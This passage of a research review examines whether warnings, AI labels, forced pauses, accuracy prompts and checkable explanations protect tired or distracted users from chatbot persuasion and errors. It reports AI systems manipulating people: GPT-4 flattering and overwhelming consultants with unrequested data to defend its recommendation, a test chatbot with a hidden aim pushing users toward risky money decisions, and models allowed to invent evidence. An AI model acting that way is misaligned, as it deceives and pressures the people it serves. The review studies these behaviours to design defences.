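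The safeguards that would help depend on whether people weigh the facts in a message or respond to how many there are. If they weigh the facts, pointing out that one is false should weaken the case, but if they respond to the number, removing one fact from a list of twelve might make little difference.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that people weigh the facts. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief in the conspiracy fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. A concise version made about a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2) but was not detectably less persuasive.

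If the political experiments' rate of 0.3 points per claim had held for that second result, losing 8.5 claims would have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points less persuasive to 6.9 points more, which excludes a loss that large. The comparison is approximate because the topics and models differed, but it suggests that a few relevant facts can persuade as much as a longer list, at least among people who care about the subject.

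In an earlier experiment by the same team, the AI also had a larger effect on people who scored higher for open-minded thinking, as one would expect if people were considering the evidence. Belief fell by about 3.7 points more for each standard deviation increase in their score. But participants completed the open-mindedness scale about 12 days after the conversation, and the statistical evidence for the link is weak.

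The 2026 experiments also fit the idea that the number of claims acts as a cue. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and Hackenburg and colleagues infer that quantity matters more than accuracy. But a false claim can also convince a careful reader, so the finding doesn't show that people were not thinking.

Attitudes based on cues should usually fade faster than those based on careful thought, so how long the effects last could help show whether people relied on cues. In the follow-up months later, AI had kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the human persuaders had, so there is no sign that its influence was especially shallow.

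A large volume of facts might also persuade by making it harder to think. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections. The message would then distract people much as the second task does in a distraction experiment, even if they began the conversation fully alert.

Researchers could separate these explanations by independently varying the number of facts, their quality and the reader's attention. The table shows how persuasion should change if an answer contains twelve facts instead of three.

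| Reader's attention | Quality of the facts | If people weigh the facts | If the number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Strong | Large increase | Some increase |
| Full | Weak | No increase, or a decrease | Some increase |
| Divided | Strong | Smaller increase | Large increase |
| Divided | Weak | Little change | Large increase |

Adding weak facts is the clearest test of whether readers respond to the number of facts or to their content. If the weak facts make a message more persuasive to distracted readers, those readers are probably responding to the number. Both explanations could also be correct for different people, with attentive readers judging the content and distracted readers relying on the number.

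Researchers would have to keep the answers equally long to separate the effect of the number of facts from the effect of length. They would also need to check that distracted readers had noticed how many facts there were. They should vary the truth of the evidence separately from its quality, since false evidence can also look strong.

### Logical answers that nobody weighs

Everyday chatbot answers also contain a lot of reasoning and evidence, even when nobody has told the model to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. An AI played the user, and a language model labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies.

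All but three of the 7,657 replies in ordinary conversations contained at least one persuasion technique. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 68.9 percent of replies, compared with 22.6 percent of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. In conversations about mental health, however, encouragement was the most common technique.

A plain explanation can count as a logical appeal, so these figures do not mean that chatbots are nearly always trying to change people's minds. The researchers did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone, and the simulated users cannot show how real people read the answers.

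The central and peripheral routes to persuasion describe how a person processes a message, not what it contains. Poungpeth and colleagues associate the models' use of logic and evidence with the central route, and the Reddit users' emotional appeals and personal stories with the peripheral route, but evidence can also persuade someone who doesn't evaluate it. Suppose a chatbot tells the sleepless user that a 12-week trial of 240 people found the supplement safe. An attentive reader might ask whether anyone in the trial was taking the same prescription drug, while a tired reader might notice only that there was a trial and order the supplement. The evidence would then work as a cue, much like the expert source in the classic experiments.

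When the researchers explicitly told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies with logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent. The share that tried to make the user reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7 percent. A chatbot that is trying to persuade may therefore give answers that look better reasoned but do less to encourage the user to think.

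## Labels, warnings and reminders

Developers who add a warning to a chatbot hope it will make users look past a confident tone or a long list of facts. For that to work, users have to see the warning, understand it, believe it, remember it when they read a doubtful claim, and apply it. Tiredness, distraction and indifference can interfere with different steps.

| What the user must do | How the sleepless user could fail | What mainly threatens this step |
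|---|---|---|
| See the warning | Stops reading before the grey line | Distraction, fatigue and indifference |
| Understand it | Thinks "mistakes" means typing errors or old news | Distraction and fatigue |
| Believe it | Assumes a large company would have fixed any dangerous errors | Trust in the company, more than tiredness |
| Remember it | Has forgotten it by the time a false claim appears | Distraction and fatigue |
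| Apply it | Knows that chatbots make mistakes but does not check this answer | All three, especially indifference |

The last column is partly inferred from older research. In the experiment by Engle-Friedman and colleagues, for example, sleepless students were more likely to skip instructions. Gilbert's work suggests that interrupted people may fail to reject a statement even after reading that it is false.

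Small losses at each step add up. If 90 percent of the alert users who reach each of the five steps complete it, 59 percent benefit from the warning (0.9⁵). If the rate for tired users is 80 percent, only 33 percent benefit.

### A short warning that halved attitude change

The best evidence for warnings comes from two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans, which Orchinik and Rand (2026) report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants read a warning of fewer than 60 words before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. It said that a language model's answers "aren't always accurate or balanced", however confident they sound. It added that models make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that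 models may stress one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers measured persuasion on a 100-point scale that combined four attitude questions with a choice of which charity should receive $100. People who had read the warning were 1.8 points less persuaded than those who had not.

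In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). A third group read the same warning and was also told which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. This reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from the effect of the general warning (p = 0.86). Each estimate could be wrong by more than 3 points, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit from telling people which side the AI will argue for.

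Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). The effect did not vary detectably between issues, or between factual and emotional appeals. General trust in generative AI fell by less than a point, a drop that could be due to chance.

Without a warning, attitudes moved by an average of 8.42 points, so a 48.1 percent reduction would be about 4 points. But when the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only 2.06 points. The two averages can differ because the amount of attitude change varied so much between issues and experiments.

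There is also reason to think the percentage is too low. The AI nearly always argued against a participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has persuaded them. Some of the 8.42 points may come from this tendency, which no warning could prevent.

### What happens when fewer people take the warning in

Attention and bot checks removed 312 of the 2,361 recruits in Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, and 144 of the 1,555 in the second. Such checks are standard because bots and people who click at random add noise that can hide a real effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues recruited 1,725 people for the AI-label experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) and dropped 124 of them after an attention check, before the experiment began.

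The exclusions matter more here than in most research because people who fail attention checks may resemble the users in question. But even if all 456 were real people, the warning had no effect on them, and the AI persuaded them as much as everyone else, including them would only lower the average reduction from 48 to about 42 percent.

The conditions in which the people who stayed in the study saw the warning are a bigger obstacle to generalising. They had agreed to take part, and they read the warning just before a conversation that could be as short as three exchanges, so they had little time to forget it. A chatbot user at home may have read a warning months ago, or may never look at the one on their screen.

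A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of users who take in the warning. Then:

average attitude shift = 8.42 × (1 − 0.481*a*)

The average shift is about 4.4 points if everyone takes in the warning (*a* = 1). If only three in ten do (*a* = 0.3), the shift is about 7.2 points, not much less than with no warning.

The formula assumes that the warning does nothing for people who miss it, and that those who take it in benefit as much as Orchinik and Rand's participants did on average. It also assumes that, without a warning, the AI would move inattentive people by the same 8.42 points. That last assumption is doubtful because people who skim may also miss much of the AI's argument.

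Some people in the experiments may also not have taken in the warning. If 80 percent did, it must have cut attitude change by about 60 percent among them to produce the overall reduction of 48.1 percent. With that larger effect, and three in ten users taking in the warning, the average shift would be 6.9 points instead of 7.2, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Another experiment gives some idea of *a* under good conditions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr put a notice about a chatbot's persuasive purpose on a page that participants could not leave for ten seconds. They had already screened out people who wrote incoherent answers or failed two attention checks. Even so, only 79.1 percent correctly recalled the notice at the end of the survey. The notice reduced persuasion by 6.7 points on average, and the researchers estimate a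 reduction of 8.6 points among those who remembered it. Like the formula, that estimate assumes the notice had no effect on the rest. Recall is an imperfect measure, since people could use a warning and later forget it, or remember it but ignore it.

### Labels of origin and warnings of intent

Gallegos and colleagues (2026) published the final results of their labelling experiment under the same title as the preprint. They had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies that few people have strong views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author label.

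The messages moved attitudes by 9.7 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, but persuasion differed by only 0.1 points between people who saw the label and people who saw none. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. The word "expert" may have offset any distrust of AI.

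Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this problem by using the European Commission's plain badge for AI-generated content. In July 2026, they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Only the disclosure varied between participants.

| What participants saw | Average attitude shift | Recalled the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points | – |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 97.8% |
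| AI label, plus the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions | 6.3 points | 79.1% |

The AI label was on a card before the chat and on banners above and below the messages throughout, so participants could hardly have missed it. But it gave them information they already had. Among participants shown no label, 98 percent still realised that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5 percent wrongly remembered seeing a label.

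A label saying that an AI wrote a message also gives people little idea of what to do next. Readers who learn that an AI wrote an argument for a tax cut still have to decide whether that makes the argument better or worse, but if they learn that the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, they have a reason to ask what it left out. Psychologists call this kind of awareness "persuasion knowledge", and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises the theory that people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it.

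Not all the research on labels of origin agrees. A review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. But how persuasive people think a message is can differ from how much it changes their minds, which is what Gallegos and colleagues measured. Labels may also be more informative on social media, where readers often cannot tell who or what produced a post. Even there, Gamage and colleagues found that labels changed beliefs about AI involvement but had little effect on engagement, according to *Sensed but Not Told*.

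The chatbot disclosure in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is a label of origin, so these results suggest that it does little to limit persuasion by a chatbot that people have knowingly opened. A duty to disclose intent might do more, but a campaign that hides its purpose from voters may also hide it from regulators. The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments avoids this problem, because a school or health service could give it without knowing any particular chatbot's instructions.

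The sleepless user would not learn from an origin label or a disclosure of intent that the answer may be wrong. Orchinik and Rand's warning included that point, but it also covered motives and one-sidedness, and their experiments do not show which part worked. They also tested the warning's effect on political attitudes, and caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

### Warnings that failed

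*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of the disclaimer shown under a chatbot's answers. Participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer changed neither their trust in AI nor how much they relied on the article when answering questions about the economy. With 603 people in six groups, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

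A longer, 174-word warning explaining why AI can produce biased or false information did only slightly better. It lowered another group's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them. In a second experiment, correcting the article's misinformation did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the longer warning eliminated it. This is a reason to tell people what is wrong with a particular answer, though a chatbot's developer usually cannot do so in advance.

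Even a specific warning may not stop a deepfake from influencing people. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fabricated video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video still influenced viewers who had read beforehand that it was fake.

A general warning seems to help more when people can easily check the answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave them suggestions but repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants followed fewer of its wrong suggestions after reading that it was wrong 20 percent of the time than after reading that it was right 80 percent of the time. A general warning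 about errors and bias also made participants less likely to pick up the AI's bias.

Those participants only needed a reason to look at the picture again, whereas someone reading about a drug interaction has nothing comparable to check. Even in this easy task, the protection was incomplete, since people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

The clearest failure involved writing suggestions instead of a conversation. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing while an AI suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote without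 help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about topics such as fracking or the death penalty. The researchers warned some of them about the AI's bias before they started and told others about it afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes a statement by co-author Mor Naaman, who said, "We told people before, and after, to be careful, and nothing helped."

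This warned people of bias and didn't just label the origin, so it counts against the idea that people only need to know which way an AI leans. The result probably differs from Orchinik and Rand's partly because a suggested phrase is not much of an argument. People writing an essay are thinking about their next sentence and may not notice anything to resist. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. They may also have partly persuaded themselves by adjusting their opinions to match what they had just written.

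Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need help at the moment a biased suggestion appears. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a similar idea in a chatbot. They had 488 people ask an AI for advice. The AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who wanted help with money towards high-risk decisions. For about half the participants, a notice interrupted the chat after the AI's third reply and explained that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure, and participants could click for an explanation.

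With these alerts, people moved 3.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, 78 percent less than the 15.3 points they moved without them. The alerts required less effort from users than an ordinary warning because they took a second to read and appeared next to the relevant text, so nobody had to remember them.

The system could identify the AI's tactic because the AI had to state its plan before each reply, an advantage few real products would have. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than by chance, and the human judges agreed only moderately with each other. A tag of this kind would also miss the supplement error, which involved no tactic.

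### Counterarguing or distrust

Whether a warning can protect tired users depends partly on how it works. It might prompt people to think of counterarguments, which takes effort, or make them trust the source less, which takes very little.

Older research on "forewarning" mostly supports the first explanation. In 1977, Petty and Cacioppo found that students told a few minutes in advance that they would hear a case against their own view used the time to think of counterarguments, and were harder to persuade. Two years later, they reported that a warning about a speaker's intent to persuade made people more resistant only if the issue affected them personally. Indifferent users might therefore get little from a warning even if they read it.

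In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn pooled the research on forewarning. People who had been warned about a message generally resisted it more after hearing it, but before hearing it they sometimes moved towards the position they expected to hear, especially on issues that mattered little to them. One explanation is that they did not want to seem gullible, and agreeing early let them feel they had made up their own minds.

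Experiments with chatbots also show signs of counterarguing. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who knew the chatbot's purpose reported looking for flaws in its arguments more than people who saw only the AI label did. They were also about twice as likely to type a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" (15.5 percent, compared with 7.5). But the researchers asked about counterarguing after measuring attitudes, so people who had not changed their minds may have inferred that they had been arguing.

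Smith and colleagues found that people who replied without resistance more often moved further towards the AI's position, although the correlation was modest (0.28). Such replies made up 40.5 percent of what people wrote before or after an alert, yet the alerts removed most of the average shift. Some people may have objected silently. Others may have stopped believing the chatbot without arguing, and their ratings of its intentions and reliability did fall sharply.

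The evidence that distrust alone is enough is weaker. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI without clearly making them rely less on the article. Orchinik and Rand reduced persuasion without a detectable fall in general trust. General trust therefore doesn't seem to reliably show whether a warning works, although people could distrust one chatbot in one conversation without trusting AI less in general.

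If warnings worked through simple distrust, they could protect someone too tired to think of an objection, but that person would also reject good advice. Suppose a user would normally accept all of 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, but accepts only half of each group after seeing a warning. The user then avoids five wrong answers but also rejects 45 right ones. The warning helps overall only if the average wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as the average right one does good. This could be true of advice on drug interactions, but probably not of recipes.

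An experiment that combined warnings with distraction could distinguish the two explanations. If a warning works by prompting people to counterargue, it should help distracted people less and mainly weaken poor arguments. If it works by making people distrustful, it should still work when they are distracted, but make them doubt good and bad advice alike. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether their warning also blocks beneficial persuasion.

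### Habituation and reminders

People stop noticing warnings they see often, an effect psychologists call habituation. Computer security offers good evidence of this. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings and found that the visual response dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. It dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

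People still heed some warnings despite habituation. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past about 70 percent of Chrome's security certificate warnings, but fewer than a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings in either Chrome or Firefox. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which may have taught people to ignore them. All of these warnings blocked the page until the user responded, unlike a line of grey text.

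A chatbot's standing disclaimer has features that encourage habituation. It looks the same every time and appears beneath good and bad answers alike, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. If two answers in 100 contained a serious error, a user who obeyed the disclaimer would have to check an average of 50 answers to find one. Users who stop checking may be making a reasonable decision about their time, even if they eventually trust a wrong answer as a result.

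Rarer warnings might hold people's attention longer. A developer could reserve them for subjects such as medicines, or for low-confidence answers, and put them beside the doubtful claim. Each warning would then be more informative, but users might assume that answers without a warning are safe.

Reminders during a conversation address forgetting but can add to habituation. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of their system, which kept a running list of the AI's tactics beside the chat. Participants rarely used the list, found it overwhelming, and thought repeated warnings could become a burden. The researchers replaced the list with an optional summary and kept only one notice that users had to read.

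A reminder's content probably matters more than its frequency. The banners in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment continuously displayed much the same message as the three-hour reminders in New York and California, and had no effect on persuasion. But the conversations lasted only two to six turns, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for three hours and may have started to think of it as a person.

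Reminders about persuasive intent are more promising, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect their effect may fade as people get used to them. Their study and Orchinik and Rand's each measured the effect only once, in a short conversation. To find out whether it lasts, researchers would have to show the same users these reminders over several weeks of ordinary use and test whether the reminders still reduced persuasion at the end.

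## Measures that make users stop and think

Users can ignore a warning, but some designs make them act or wait before they can continue. A chatbot could ask for the user's own answer first, delay its reply for half a minute, or ask the user to give a reason before accepting the reply. Researchers call these "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis serves the same purpose. Gentler measures include questions that remind people to consider accuracy, and explanations that let them inspect the AI's reasoning.

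### An experiment with photos of meals

The experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the basis for a lot of later research on cognitive forcing. Its 199 participants looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

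Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Another design had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent of the time with the forcing designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8 percent to 27 percent with forcing. People without AI answered 49 percent of the same questions correctly, so forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

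People handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability, but some participants may have trusted the AI less because they had caught its errors. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex but did not like them significantly less.

The researchers also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Some of them were probably the inattentive users whom forcing is supposed to help.

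### Who benefits from forcing

Buçinca and colleagues divided participants into halves by need for cognition. The table shows what each half did when the AI was wrong.

| Outcome | Need for cognition | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | High | 77% | 57% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Low | 50% | 37% |
| Picked the right ingredient | High | 8% | 29% |
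| Picked the right ingredient | Low | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | High | 2% | 11% |
| Also chose the best replacement | Low | 3% | 6% |

High and low scorers both became significantly better at picking the right ingredient, but only high scorers became significantly better at the whole task or significantly less likely to accept the AI's wrong choice. Forcing could therefore widen the gap between people who like thinking and people who don't. Not everyone will use a 30-second wait to think. Low scorers also made more mistakes of their own, and extra time is little help to someone who cannot work out the answer.

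The evidence for a wider gap is modest. The result was significant in one group and not in the other, which does not show that the groups differ. Their gains in picking the right ingredient were fairly close, at 21 and 17 points. The high scorers also had more room to improve because they had accepted more of the AI's wrong choices to begin with.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion, however. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which 373 people used AI recommendations to make decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

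### Trials with language models

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. The 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

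People who examined the plan's assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes to it, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. An adjusted analysis linked the assumptions exercise to less accurate feedback than no exercise. The outcome in that analysis may have been coded in reverse, because the results also show people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. Either way, the trial is weak evidence that making users stop and think works. Need for cognition had only a marginal link with accuracy, and that link doesn't show whether the exercises helped high scorers more.

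Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six obstacles into a chatbot and had 24 people write short texts with each one. Chen and Gero didn't plant errors in the chatbot's answers, so they could study users' effort and involvement but not whether the obstacles protected them. All six obstacles increased workload and frustration, and with each one people took longer on average than when writing without AI.

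Of the obstacles, drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's caused the least frustration, but it was the only one that did not help people remember what they had written. Another obstacle required prompts of at least 20 words. One participant got round it by adding strings of repeated letters, and another by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes an investment experiment with two AI tools. One recommended funds outright, while the other asked people for their plan and reasons before commenting. People who explained their plan first had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades, but participants split evenly over which tool they preferred.

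Asking people for their own answers first therefore has some support, mainly for tasks they know something about. But a sleepless user asking about a supplement might type "probably fine" and then read a chatbot's answer that agrees. According to *AI Watchdog*, measures that force users to think also remain untested against manipulative tactics in multi-turn conversations.

### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt requires much less effort. It is a brief reminder to think about truth, such as a request to judge whether one headline is accurate. Chen and Gero cite evidence that such prompts can improve the quality of the news people later share. The usual explanation is that people care about accuracy but are thinking about something else when they share.

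In 2022, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. Accuracy prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10 percent. The effect was larger among more attentive and more reflective people, so even this light measure seems to be least helpful to people who are inattentive or unreflective.

Those experiments measured sharing rather than belief. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a supplement is safe presumably already wants a true answer, so a reminder that truth matters may add little. The reminder might help more if it led to an easy way to check the answer.

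### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. In simplified form, a person checks when:

chance of catching an error × harm avoided > effort of checking

Five studies with 731 people in total tested this idea. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

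The highlighted route made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, but not in the small or medium ones. Small mazes were easy to solve, so the route saved little effort. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") helped no more than the answer alone, because following it was hard work. In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. This fits Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where money and feedback also helped.

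This account suggests why making checking easier might help unmotivated users more than demanding effort from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking an answer is worth 5 points to each of two users. Checking takes a rested user 4 points of effort and a tired one 8, so only the rested user checks. If a link to the relevant sentence in a drug leaflet halves the effort, to 2 and 4, the tired user starts checking too and gets all of the extra protection. But the reduction has to be large enough. If the link cuts the effort by only a quarter, to 3 and 6, the tired user still won't check.

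A forced delay of 30 seconds lasts just as long whether or not the user thinks, so users cannot save time by not thinking. The delay does not reduce the mental effort of thinking, which is probably a bigger obstacle than time for someone who is tired.

There is little direct evidence that easy checks help unmotivated people more. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the benefit of the highlighted route to vary with need for cognition in the largest mazes, but did not find this. In the medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that the route made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition, which fits the idea but needs a planned test.

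Errors are also unusually easy to see in a maze, because a false route has to cross a wall somewhere. A chatbot can give a false answer about a supplement and support it with a consistent, well-written explanation. Checking the answer is useful only if users compare it with something the chatbot did not make up.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a participant who was thinking aloud said that more explanation from ChatGPT would make it easier to rely on. In the controlled experiment that followed, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. But a source still has to be quick to use. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study clicked on few of the references that chatbots gave them.

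### When more information means more agreement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether showing more of an AI's reasoning helps people catch its errors. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 percent of the time. The simplest display showed only a verdict, while the most detailed one added separate verdicts based on the car's photos and its specifications, with an explanation for each verdict.

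| Response to the AI's advice | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected it when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |

People with the richest display agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose, from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, because the AI was usually right. If the two changes in the table stayed the same, the richest display would reduce accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 47 percent of the time. That calculation counts every mistake equally, but one wrong answer about a drug interaction could matter more than many right ones about cars.

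Much of the change came from cases where the photo-based and specification-based verdicts matched. Showing people both verdicts in those cases cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. They seem to have treated the match as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that matching verdicts were no more likely to be right than conflicting ones. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Showing a conflict between the verdicts did not change people's decisions.

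The explanations did less harm than the separate verdicts. They made people more likely to follow correct advice and did not significantly reduce how often people rejected wrong advice. But they did not help people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Everyone in the experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car. This pause did not stop people from treating agreement as proof, and there was no comparison group without it to show whether it helped.

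### Arguing with the AI

The Boston Consulting Group study suggests that effort can also backfire when people direct it at the chatbot. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of the consultants questioned GPT-4's answers, as a careful user should.

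GPT-4 first responded by adding statistics and other information to support its original recommendation. If a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. After more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, its own credibility and its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes some of this material as unrequested data that could overwhelm people and persuade them to override their own expert judgement.

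The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, defending a recommendation was not necessarily a fault. A log of the model's tactics also cannot show how many consultants would have decided better if they had asked fewer questions. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a model's defence of its own answer as an independent check. According to Walsh, the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. Using separate systems also spares the user some of the work, although Mishra and colleagues' results indicate that two systems can agree and both be wrong.

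### What these measures cost

Delays add up quickly. Suppose one chatbot answer in 50 contains a serious error and every answer comes with a 30-second wait. A user then meets one serious error per 25 minutes of waiting. If the wait stops them accepting about one wrong answer in six, as forcing did in the meal experiment, they avoid one error per two and a half hours or so of waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest making users stop and think only where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time, but a developer who chose those cases by the model's own uncertainty would miss errors made with high confidence.

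Annoyed users may also turn a measure off or move to a chatbot without one. One of Chen and Gero's participants called writing 100 words to get 50 back "not a good trade-off". Zhang and Reicherts interviewed airline pilots, who said they would not trust AI blindly but also rejected reviewing every recommendation. In their other research, overreliance grew with repeated use, even when sessions were short and spread over a longer period. A one-hour experiment therefore cannot establish whether people would still think during the hundredth pause.

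None of these experiments recruited tired people, who have the most reason to avoid a measure that demands effort. Writing a reason or predicting an answer takes attention they are short of, so they may type anything that lets them continue. Waiting half a minute is easier, but it does not reduce their tiredness.

A much longer pause could help. If the sleepless user's order for the supplement did not go through until morning, they could reconsider it when rested instead of having to think harder at night. Such a delay might suit a purchase better than a conversation. Chen and Gero dropped long delays from their chatbot designs because the delays seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

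## Safeguards built into the model

If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a supplement, waiting until morning to order it doesn't correct the answer. An accurate answer, or one that made its uncertainty obvious, would have made a warning or pause unnecessary. Developers can instruct or train a model to be truthful, test it for manipulation before release, match its wording to its confidence, or have it adapt to the person it is talking to. These measures require much less of users, who must still pay attention to notice when an answer leaves something out or mentions uncertainty only in the fifth paragraph.

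### Instructing a model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. Three of the experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version with almost all its safeguards trained away, and another used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

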